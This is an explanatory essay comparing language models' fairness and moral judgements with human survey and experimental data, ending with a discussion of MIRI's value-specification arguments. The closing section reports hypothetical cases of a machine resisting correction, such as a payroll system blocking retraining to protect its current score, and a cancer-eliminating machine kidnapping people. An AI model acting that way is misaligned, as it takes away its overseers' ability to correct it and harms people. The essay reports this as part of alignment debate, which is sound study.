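| Kim | +2 | +2 | 6 | 6 | Both say yes |
| Lev | -2 | -1 | -5 | -4 | Both say no |
| Mona | +1 | +3 | 5 | 7 | Both say yes |
| Nils | -1 | +3 | 1 | 5 | Both say yes |
| Olga | +3 | -2 | 4 | -1 | A says yes, B says no |

The judges reach the same verdict on each of the first four workers, and their scores for these workers have a correlation of 0.94. Nils made little effort, but his output is high enough to satisfy both judges, so his case is a poor test of whether they weigh the factors differently. Only Olga's case shows that they do. She worked harder than anyone, perhaps with a broken scanner, and produced less than average.

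How often such a case turns up depends on how closely effort and output go together. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, centred on the average, the share of workers on whom the judges disagree is

arccos(*r*) / 180°

where *r* is the correlation between the judges' scores. If effort and output are unrelated, *r* is 0.80 and the judges disagree about 20 percent of the time. If effort and output have a correlation of 0.8, *r* rises to 0.98 and they disagree only 7 percent of the time. A test on randomly chosen workers would then find that Judge B predicts Judge A's verdicts with 93 percent accuracy. The remaining 7 percent would be people like Olga, whose hard work came to little, and idle colleagues who did well anyway. Disputes over bonuses are probably more common among such people than among the rest.

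### A whistleblower's motives

Weights can also differ when models and people disagree about why someone acted. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, compares five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. All read about Dr Schmitt, who bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated Bauer's motives and moral character from 1 to 6. The researchers collected 800 sets of ratings from each model for each group, giving the model a new age, gender and student status each time.

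The models mostly ranked Bauer's character as people did, lowest when Bauer stayed silent and highest when Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator. But their ratings of Bauer's motives differed from people's. The table shows how much each rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| Rating | People | Five models |
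|---|---|---|
| Has good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted out of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | -0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted out of self-interest | -0.80 | -3.07 to -0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | -0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated Bauer's wish to help others about the same whether Bauer reported the fraud or stayed silent. They mainly saw a report as a sign of a stronger sense of duty, and of slightly more malice. All five models also rated the wish to help higher after a report. The change in people's ratings was -0.01, but with only 125 people the true change could be as high as +0.48, so the model with the smallest change, +0.65, may not be far off. The changes for the other four models, all +1.74 or more, are clearly too large.

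Malice also counted for less in four of the five models than it did for people. For each additional point of hostility they saw in Bauer, people rated Bauer's character about 0.14 points lower, while those models lowered it by at most 0.07 points. If the hospital later dismissed Bauer, some people might find this less unfair because they think the report was an act of revenge, and a model that rarely infers revenge would not predict their reaction. Rescaling the model's approval ratings would not help, because the motive it inferred would still be wrong.

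Wu and Dreher acknowledge several limits. They used a single scenario and five models, and did not register their analysis in advance. Respondents rated motives and character together, so it is unclear whether the motives influenced the judgement of character. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which distorts estimates of how closely two ratings are related. The two groups of respondents read slightly different versions of the scenario. The larger group, whose version presented them as having only heard about the events later, attributed 0.34 points less duty to Bauer, while the models' ratings hardly changed between versions. But the larger group was also older and recruited differently, so the wording may not explain why the two groups differed.

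### Proposing a division and choosing one

Allocation problems test the weights more directly, because every division favours some principle over another. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, took ten problems from a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe and put each one 100 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one problem, three people must share three items and 5 units of money. They value the items differently:

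| | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Stefan | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Tariq | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Rosa gets the first item, Stefan the second and Tariq the third, they have 45, 40 and 45. If Stefan also gets the money, everyone has 45, although Tariq would still rather have Rosa's item. If Tariq gets the money instead, nobody envies anyone, but the totals are 45, 40 and 50. In the original study, 55.1 percent of people proposed the equal division and 12.7 percent the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division 8 percent of the time, Gemini twice in 100 attempts, and the other two models never.

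The same pattern appeared in problems without money. In one, 32.6 percent of people chose the only perfectly equal division, but one model proposed it once and the others never did. Across the problems, models favoured efficient divisions, where nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when these were very unequal. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah likewise found in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that several models, when told to be fair, tended to raise the group's total welfare instead of spreading benefits equally.

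The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, including the one with Rosa, Stefan and Tariq. Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in four of the five. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

Proposing a division requires searching many options, since three items can be handed out among three people in 27 ways even before the money is divided. The models' explanations suggest that they gave the items one by one to whoever valued them highly, and sometimes compared the totals incorrectly. GPT-4o's proposals therefore probably understate how much weight it gives to equality, while Gemini's and Llama's choices from the menu confirm that they give it little. The menu may also have encouraged equal choices, since it contained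 only divisions that people had often proposed. No human group chose from it, so GPT-4o's 60 percent cannot be compared with a human figure. Newer models are much better at arithmetic and search, so the gap between proposing and choosing may have narrowed.

### Accepting a share

People also judge fairness when they are recipients themselves. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with 150 people who imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Each person answered ten questions, and each model answered all 1,500. In one case, the whole treasure was worth $236 to the respondent and their own share was worth $73. That share passes a simple test of proportionality because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, or $59.

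The models' answers matched those of individual people 55 to 67 percent of the time. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 percent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. These figures alone are weak evidence of whether the models weigh the factors as people do, because people disagreed with one another. Where people split evenly, any answer could match only half of them.

Asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30 percent. Both were most likely to accept a division without envy. They differed mainly on near misses, such as a division where someone envies another person's share but wouldn't if one item were removed from it. People accepted these about half the time, and the most advanced models almost never did. When items can't be split, a division without envy often doesn't exist, so a model negotiating for someone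 could reject a deal that person would have accepted.

The form of the question also mattered. In some versions, respondents could swap their share for another pirate's, and keeping it counted as judging it fair. The rate of fair judgements fell from 73 to 31 percent for people, but only from 30 to 26 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra. This measure is doubtful, since someone may consider a share fair and still swap it for a better one. But the swaps did reveal a difference in motives. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, while a substantial fraction of people did. All the models took mutually beneficial swaps more than 80 percent of the time, while people took them less than half the time.

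The researchers could examine written reasoning from three models. When each model was told only its own share and asked whether that share was acceptable, it usually checked whether the share was at least a quarter of the value. When the question was about swapping, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A company using such a model could therefore change its standard of fairness unintentionally by asking a different question.

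These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones, where models accepted large inequalities. The difference may come from the models' role, since Hosseini and Khanna asked them to divide goods among others, whereas Han and colleagues made them recipients who could compare their share with someone else's. The studies also used different models and problems, so this explanation is a guess. Neither study included recipients who differed in need or work record, and Han and colleagues list this among their limitations.

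### Need and trade-offs

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney and differ in features such as age, drinking before the diagnosis and number of dependants. Drinking bears on whether patients caused their own need, and the number of dependants bears on who else would suffer. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, models usually agreed with the majority of people, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Models agreed with people less about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer.

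The differences grew when these features conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight types of patient: young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. People generally put age first, but could prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. The other features could affect these models' choices only when the patients tied on age or drinking, respectively. The DeepSeek models would therefore disagree with the other two whenever a young heavy drinker was paired with an old light drinker.

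Training on people's choices reduced the gap. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, but a simple decision tree trained only on the same training decisions did just as well, at 78 percent. The improvement evidently came from the new human data, and the model's general knowledge of people gave it no advantage over the tree.

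### Paying to punish unfairness

Economic games show how much people and models will give up for fairness. In one game, a player sees how somebody else divided 30 units with a partner, and can pay to punish the divider. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that people punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped once the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high. The cost also affected their decisions less. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

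A split of 16:14 is barely unfair, and many people would let it pass. The models instead acted as though any departure from equality called for punishment, much as one feature settled the kidney cases. GPT-4 did make gradual judgements in the box-lifting game, where its bonuses rose steadily with force, but it was judging output instead of effort.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and concludes that their results can't yet be combined in a meta-analysis. In one of the studies, by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly in the dictator game than people do. This makes the model a poor guide to what people will give, even if its behaviour might count as better.

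### Finding what matters

In all these experiments, researchers picked out the relevant features for the model, a weakness shared by most tests of moral judgement. In two experiments, Kilov and colleagues tested whether six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could find the features themselves. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a situation, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else it would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Hundreds of other people then picked the better answer from each of a series of pairs.

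The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, which mostly contain only relevant details. Judges thought four of the models identified the relevant features better than the public did, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 unpublished scenarios, with the moral language removed and the relevant features placed among irrelevant details. No model identified the features better than the public did, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance declined the most. The researchers' estimates imply that judges would prefer its list to the human one about 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second. Judges also thought Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash weighted the features worse than the public did.

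Once the models had listed their features, they were about as good as people at explaining them and drawing conclusions. At least some models were worse at identifying what mattered than at reasoning about it.

The comparison has some weaknesses. For each scenario, the researchers chose the best of several human answers, so the models were compared with good lay answers rather than typical ones. The judges may have responded to style as well as content. They rated professional philosophers no higher than the public, which could mean that lay people are very good at this task or that the judges couldn't recognise expertise. A model's stated weights may also differ from those behind its verdict. Nobody checked whether changing a feature with a weight of 40 affected the verdict more than changing one with a weight of 10.

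The second set of scenarios was new as well as more cluttered, so models may have done better on the first set because they had seen those scenarios in training. To separate the effect of clutter from that of novelty, researchers could write new scenarios with and without the irrelevant details and compare how well the same models do on each version.

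## Whose fairness judgements a model learns

People disagree about how to weigh effort and luck, so no model can weigh them "as people do". Views differ enough between countries that a model could predict most Norwegians' choices and still be wrong about many people in China.

### Six dollars in sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which hold about 80 percent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country in 2018. Each respondent decided how to split $6 between two real workers who had done a job online. One worker was due to get all the money and the other nothing. The respondent could keep that split, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

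Some respondents learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the more productive worker had won. The rest also heard that a lottery had decided, but half of any money they took from the winner would be lost on its way to the loser. The researchers measured the inequality that each respondent left as

|*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*)

where *x* and *y* are the workers' final pay. This is 1 if the winner keeps everything, 0.5 if the workers get $4.50 and $1.50, and 0 if they get the same.

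According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.366 when luck determined the workers' earnings and 0.678 when merit did. Making redistribution costly only raised the figure for luck to 0.417. People therefore cared much more about why earnings differed than about the cost of redistribution. In a draft presentation of the results, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) put the effect of merit at 0.26 instead of 0.31, still five times the effect of cost.

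The researchers sorted people by three ideals from Cappelen's earlier experiment with Norwegian students. Egalitarians split the money equally even when merit decided the winner, libertarians let the winner keep it even when luck decided, and meritocrats accept inequality from merit but not from luck. No respondent judged both a merit case and a luck case, so the researchers estimated the size of each type by comparing groups of respondents. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that about 50 percent of people worldwide are meritocrats, 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. These shares can only be approximate, because if 30 percent split the money equally when merit decided, an average of 0.678 would mean that only about 4 percent chose the middle option, which seems too few.

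Countries differed most over luck. The newspaper reports that meritocrats exceed 60 percent in Northern Europe and North America, egalitarians exceed 45 percent in some African and Latin American countries, and libertarians make up 35 to 40 percent in China and parts of East Asia. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, makes the stronger claim that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from luck and Chinese respondents the most.

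Some of this difference may come from how people understood the question. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out that people in some cultures don't believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. A respondent who sees a lottery win as destiny is judging a different event from one who sees it as chance. Respondents also chose a payment without having to say whether it was fair, and some may have left the payments unchanged because they didn't want to interfere.

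National averages also hide disagreement within countries. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, report that Norway and the United States have very similar shares of meritocrats, but that Americans accept more inequality because more of them are libertarians and fewer are egalitarians. A model that learned only that Americans are more tolerant of inequality would be wrong about a large minority of them.

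Results from small-scale societies vary even more. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and his co-authors reported ultimatum games from 15 societies of foragers, herders and farmers, in which average offers ranged from 26 to 58 percent of the money. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the recipient in the giver's debt. A model that assumed a bigger share always seems fairer would not have predicted this. Almås and colleagues summarise the study as showing that people in every society departed substantially from pure selfishness. How much a society traded in markets and gained from cooperation helped to predict behaviour, but the characteristics of individual players did not. Offers are imperfect evidence of what people judge fair, though, because a player may offer more just to avoid a refusal.

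### Writers, annotators and raters

Few of the Au or Gnau have written anything that a language model could learn from. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPT models learned chiefly from English text by people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The models match people from other societies less closely.

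A model's predictions can be far off for a country that supplies little of its training text. Suppose 10 percent of people in one country and 60 percent in another think a lottery winner should keep everything. If nine-tenths of the text comes from the first country and the rest from the second, a model that learned the pooled share would predict 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 percent in both. That is 5 points too high for the first country and 45 points too low for the second.

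A model also learns from the judgements of paid annotators, who for Delphi were mostly educated white Americans. Many of the situations they judged came from online forums, where users had chosen which disputes to describe. Those situations left out the unfair treatment that people in other places, or people who don't post online, would have described.

Developers also train most current language models to produce the kind of answer that people prefer when comparing pairs. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, describes about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

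This kind of training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that calls a pay cut fair and 40 percent prefer one that calls it unfair. The usual method gives the more popular answer a higher reward, then trains the model to seek reward while penalising it for departing from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

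new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If β = 0.1 and the model began at even odds, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model would call the pay cut fair 98 percent of the time, although two in five raters disagreed. Real training only approximates this result, but it pushes the model in the same direction whenever developers reward the more popular answer.

Written principles reflect the judgements of whoever writes them. Anthropic's staff wrote most of the constitution that guides its Claude models. In 2023, the company also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. This involved far more people than a company's staff, but they all came from one country.

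Differences in training may explain why models from different companies disagree about the same disputes. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested three models on dilemmas from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Before the models debated the cases, GPT judged that the person asking was not in the wrong in 79 to 85 percent of them, compared with about 55 percent for Claude and about 51 percent for Gemini.

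### Disputes that divide a forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", users describe a dispute, and others reply with one of five labels: the poster was in the wrong, the other party was, everyone was, nobody was, or there isn't enough information. Only direct replies that contain a label count towards the final verdict, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026).

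In 2021 Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi used such disputes to build Scruples, a dataset of 32,000 real-life anecdotes with some 625,000 judgements, about 20 per anecdote. Most earlier datasets stored one correct answer per item, but Scruples records how many people chose each label, so a model can learn how divided they were. Language models of the time had difficulty judging the full stories but did much better on simplified situations.

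Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, made the most direct comparison between this kind of disagreement and the answers of newer models. They collected disputes users had posted on Reddit in the second half of 2024 and kept only the replies that judged the poster to be either in the wrong or not in the wrong. Since models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical language, then asked it three times whether the story came from the forum. They discarded every story it recognised even once, which left 7.2 percent, or 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each.

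They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then calculated

gap = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

If 55 percent of people found an act acceptable and a model called it acceptable 90 percent of the time, the gap would be 0.35. The GPT models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel that drew its answers from several companies' models did slightly better, at 0.22.

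An average of 0.25 is hard to interpret by itself. The researchers had nearly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, so it is possible to work out what two very simple programs would score. One always gives the majority's verdict, and the other tosses a coin:

| Share of people in the majority | Always the majority's verdict | Coin toss | GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | small |
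| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | about 0.34 |
| Average over all levels | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 0.25 |

Both programs would average 0.25, the same as the GPT models. The models were much more useful than a coin flip on clear cases but much worse on contested ones, where they often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". On an evenly split dispute, such a model's answers give the user no sign that half of all onlookers would disagree.

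Some of the gap may come from the method. People judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings, which may have left out details that turned readers against the poster. The filter also kept the stories that look least like the forum's usual material. Neither problem explains why the gap grew as people agreed less, unless the retellings distorted contested stories more than others.

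The models' explanations were also less varied than people's. Ten values, including autonomy, care and honesty, made up 81.6 percent of the values that models cited, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Justice accounted for 3.6 percent of the models' mentions and 2.2 percent of people's.

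Other studies support this. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times and compared the results with answers from 19 populations. The questionnaire has separate scales for equality and proportionality, the two principles that conflict when a manager divides a bonus. Across its six scales, the model's answers varied 43 to 121 times less than people's. The researchers compare this to asking one participant the same question repeatedly, because the variation reflects how sure the model is, not how much people differ. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but newer ones may be even more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer found that on dilemmas chosen for their ambiguity, newer releases from most companies stuck to the moral rule more firmly than older ones, whereas an earlier study had found models close to undecided.

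Even an accurate percentage would not show how strongly people hold their views. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* measures how certain commenters sound. On one post it describes, 39 percent of the majority's comments sounded certain, compared with 90 percent of the minority's. An employer might reasonably worry more about a small group that is sure it has been cheated than about a large one that mildly approves.

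### Another persona, another language

Asking a model to answer as somebody else did not narrow the gap when Russo and colleagues tried it. They gave the model an age and gender drawn from what the forum's users had disclosed about themselves. In another version, they estimated users' age, gender and politics from the other forums where they had commented. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, slightly larger than for GPT models without a persona.

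Personas of this kind may fail because age and gender are weak predictors of what someone finds fair. In the experiment with the $6, women left 0.013 less inequality than men on a scale from 0 to 1. People with higher education left 0.008 less than those with little, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling respondents that merit had decided changed the inequality they left by 0.259, about 20 times the difference between women and men. A model that answered very differently as a woman than as a man would exaggerate this small gender difference.

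Nationality matters more, at least where luck is concerned, so there are larger differences for a national persona to capture. Esin Durmus and colleagues tested national personas in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using questions from international opinion surveys. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to consider a country's perspective, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes. Translating the questions was less reliable, since the answers did not necessarily become most similar to those of people who speak the language.

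Translating a question into Mandarin might not be enough to make a model's answer reflect what Mandarin speakers find fair, because a model that learns mostly from English can apply the same associations when it answers in Mandarin. Text in a language also comes from a particular subset of its speakers, and Spanish or Arabic text comes from many countries.

The survey questions covered politics, religion and much else, so the results may not carry over to fairness. The $6 experiment would be a good test. Researchers could give a model the choice in the languages of the 60 countries, with and without a national persona, and compare how often it picks each answer with how often people there did. The national results have been public since 2020, and a model may simply repeat from its training data that Norwegians share and Chinese respondents don't. So researchers should also change the task,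 for instance by replacing the workers with fishermen and the lottery with the weather, and ask new human respondents about it.

### Prejudice that people consider fair

The more closely a model imitates a population, the more it also imitates that population's prejudices. Huang and Mo (2023), in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, report that people outside Western, rich and democratic countries often consider hierarchies of gender, race and religion fair and see no need to correct them. But people everywhere object to inequality that comes from family wealth. Someone who lets a lottery winner keep $6 may therefore still object to the advantages of being born rich, so a model needs to learn something more specific than that this person "accepts luck".

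If a model labels it fair to pay a woman less than a man for the same work, the label could be an error or an accurate prediction of what people think. It is an error if most people in the population disagree and the model was trained on old or unrepresentative text. It is an accurate prediction if most of them think the lower wage is fair. The model's output is the same in both cases, so only a survey can distinguish them. More data from the population would correct the error, but if most people do hold the prejudice, it would make the model predict that prejudice more reliably.

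Text also adds its own distortions. For example, news stories mention some groups mainly in connection with crime, so an embedding trained on these stories may place the name of such a group near words for punishment. A fairness vector with "was sent to prison and punished" at one end could then score a sentence as less fair merely because it mentions the group, even if nobody who wrote the stories would have judged the act it describes as less fair.

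### Would the actor accept it?

Izzidien and colleagues turn to the golden rule to correct for prejudice, asking whether the actor would accept the act if someone did it to them. Suppose a Danish landlord refuses a flat to a Roma family because they are Roma. He would object if a Roma landlord refused him because he was Danish, so the act fails the test no matter how many of his neighbours approve. A programmer could apply a version of this test to a fairness vector by swapping the two groups in a sentence. If "the Danish landlord refused the Roma family" scores as fairer than "the Roma landlord refused the Danish family", the difference must come from the names of the groups, since the act is the same.

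The rule works less well when the actor and the recipient want different things. Ines manages a shop and doesn't celebrate Christmas. Every year she gives the Christmas shift to Karl, whose children are at home that day. Ines would happily accept the same treatment, so her decision satisfies the rule, even though Karl has good reason to feel unfairly treated.

Ines could instead ask whether she would accept having to work every year on the day that mattered most to her. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has told her what matters to Karl. A model would need the same information, and a one-line description seldom contains it. The revised rule can also be too strict. If Karl hated every shift equally, Ines would not accept any of them in his place, even though someone has to work.

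Deserved punishment causes the opposite problem. A judge who sends a thief to prison would not want to go to prison herself, so a literal reading of the golden rule makes the punishment unfair. Kant objected in 1785 that a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge. Under this reading, "the court convicted the criminal" would be unfair for the same reason as "the jury convicted the innocent", but a measure of fairness needs to separate these cases.

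One could ask whether the judge would accept prison if she had committed the theft. She might say that she would hate it but couldn't call it unfair. That answer is sensible, but it relies on her existing judgement about what thieves deserve. A model that didn't already grasp what people deserve could not learn it by applying the golden rule.

Even the correction for prejudice is incomplete. Some people who support a hierarchy would say they'd accept a lower place in it if they had been born there, and some people in a lower place do accept it. The rule catches the landlord because he wants an exception for himself, but it misses prejudices that people apply consistently. Huang and Mo's findings suggest that such prejudices are common.

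### Learn the average, the spread or each group

No correction makes everyone's judgements agree, so a designer has to decide what a model should learn from people who disagree. The simplest choice is the average. It needs few judgements per case, raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out, and it gives a single answer to someone who needs one.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests a more ambitious argument for pooling. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be, so that nobody could favour their own position. A language model instead represents many social identities without occupying any of them, so it may approximate an impartial "view from everywhere". The paper treats this as a hypothesis to investigate, not an established fact.

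Pooling could reduce one kind of bias. If text contains the complaints of both landlords and tenants, a model that learned from both may favour neither. But this requires that both sides wrote about as much, or that the designer corrected for the imbalance. If one country receives nine-tenths of the weight, the pooled view is mostly that country's. An average can also match nobody's view. If half of a population rates a pay cut at -4 and half at +4, the average is 0, which suggests indifference. A further objection to using the average as a standard of fairness is that opinions, unlike guesses at an ox's weight, have no true value to converge on.

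Learning the spread of judgements avoids the false impression of indifference. A designer can always calculate an average from a spread, but not the reverse. It also becomes possible to reward a model for honest uncertainty. One common score, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. If 60 percent of people call an act unfair, and the model must predict the answer of a person drawn at random, these are the expected scores:

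| Forecast that the person says "unfair" | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.5² | 0.25 |

Simple accuracy would score the first two forecasts equally, because both favour the majority. The Brier score penalises the forecast with unwarranted certainty, ranking it below an uninformative one.

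Russo and colleagues brought a model's answers closer to the spread of human judgements without retraining it. They counted how often people cited each of 60 values in disputes about a given topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random in proportion to those counts and told the model to judge with them in mind, so one answer might stress honesty and another family harmony. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most contested disputes.

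The improvement is large, but a typical gap of 0.05 looks too small. With about 32 answers from people and 32 from the model, chance would typically produce a gap of 0.08 to 0.10 on an evenly split dispute, even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. A gap of 0.05 would require many more answers per contested dispute than the average. The researchers also drew their counts from all the explanations in the dataset, including those for the test disputes. A test on new disputes would show how much of the gain remains.

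Learning the spread of opinion also has drawbacks. When opinion is almost evenly split, a share estimated from 100 people has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so reliable training data need many more judgements than the three or so per item that a majority vote uses. The spread doesn't show who holds which view either. If 40 percent of people call something unfair, workers and managers may object at similar rates, or nearly all the workers may object and hardly any of the managers.

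A designer who wants to keep that information can train a model to predict each group's judgements separately. An employer planning to change a bonus scheme in India could then forecast what workers there will think, without relying on an average dominated by Americans. Separate forecasts would also show when a scheme that seems fair to head office will seem unfair to the people it affects.

But someone has to choose the groups, and their number grows quickly. Sixty countries, two genders and three levels of education make 360 groups, which at 100 people each would require 36,000 judgements of a single act. Many of the divisions would be pointless, since gender and education had tiny effects in the experiment with the $6. Group forecasts also encourage stereotyping. Even if 60 percent of a country's people are meritocrats, a model that treats everyone there as a meritocrat will be wrong about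 the other 40 percent. Each group's model will also reproduce that group's prejudices, including those against its own members.

The three choices can be combined. A model can predict the spread of judgements within each group, and statisticians have a standard way to handle groups with little data, which is to mix the group's own result with the overall one:

estimate = *w* × group's share + (1 − *w*) × overall share, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

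*n* is the number of people asked in the group, and *k* is the variance of answers within groups divided by the variance between groups. Suppose opinion is split almost evenly, so the variance within groups is about 0.25. If countries typically differ from the overall share by 15 points, *k* is 0.25 / 0.15², or about 11, and with 100 people the estimate gives 90 percent of the weight to the country's own answers. If men and women typically differ from the overall share by only one point, *k* is 2,500, and with 100 people in each group their separate answers get 4 percent of the weight. The data then determine how much each division matters, so the designer doesn't have to assume in advance that everyone is alike or that no one is.

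## Whether an accurate model of fairness judgements makes a system act fairly

If a model could forecast every group's judgements accurately, a manager could use the forecasts to avoid decisions that workers would find unfair, or to find out which unfair decisions they would put up with. The forecasts would be equally accurate either way, so their effect depends on the manager's aims. A machine that makes decisions itself could also use them in either way, depending on its goal.

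### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Soares argued in 2015 that a machine clever enough to work out what its designers wanted would not pursue it unless they had built it to do so. He compared this to people, who enjoy sex because it led their ancestors to reproduce but don't give up contraception when they learn this. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer cells without harming the patient might kidnap people for experiments even though it knew that nobody wanted this.

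The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, stressed a further difficulty, that of writing human values down, when it announced the paper in *New report* (2015). A designer therefore has to state the right goal and also get the machine to pursue it. Progress on one task might leave the other as hard as before, and a later dispute about language models concerns how much progress on stating the goal is worth.

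Soares also explains why a machine might resist correction. Suppose a payroll system acts to maximize a score that gives too much weight to equal shares. More training would correct the score, and the system would then make fewer equal divisions. That outcome rates lower on the current score, so the system may block the training if it can.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

By 2023, GPT-4 could give sensible answers to many moral questions, and some people concluded that MIRI had exaggerated the difficulty of aligning machines with human values. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes a narrower claim. He accepts that MIRI never expected an advanced machine to be ignorant of human values, but says it did expect it to be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He argues that GPT-4 comes close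 to being such a function, because anyone can describe an outcome and ask it whether the outcome is good. This requires more than understanding values, since a machine could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent.

Barnett points to older stories about instructions being followed too literally. In one by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Language models usually do what users mean, which Barnett takes as evidence that specifying values is easier than MIRI thought, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

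Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the essay that he had never thought a superintelligent machine would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared better predictions to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be necessary but are no reason to expect the machine to work.

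Despite the heated tone, the two sides agree on a good deal:

- A sufficiently advanced machine would understand what people value.
- Understanding does not by itself make a machine pursue those values.
- GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person, or nearly so.
- Language ability arrived earlier than MIRI expected. Rob Bensinger, who also worked there, said so explicitly.

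Barnett and a critic disagree about how much a model that answers moral questions helps. Barnett accepted another participant's summary of the argument, which was that a programmer can now specify human values in a very short message, by telling the machine to call GPT and ask what is good. The critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. But a stranger on the phone wouldn't know the details of the decision, and couldn't keep up with a machine that makes thousands of them. A language model inside the machine could have the same information as the rest of the system and assess every plan. The analogy therefore understates how useful the model would be, although the machine could still ignore its answers.

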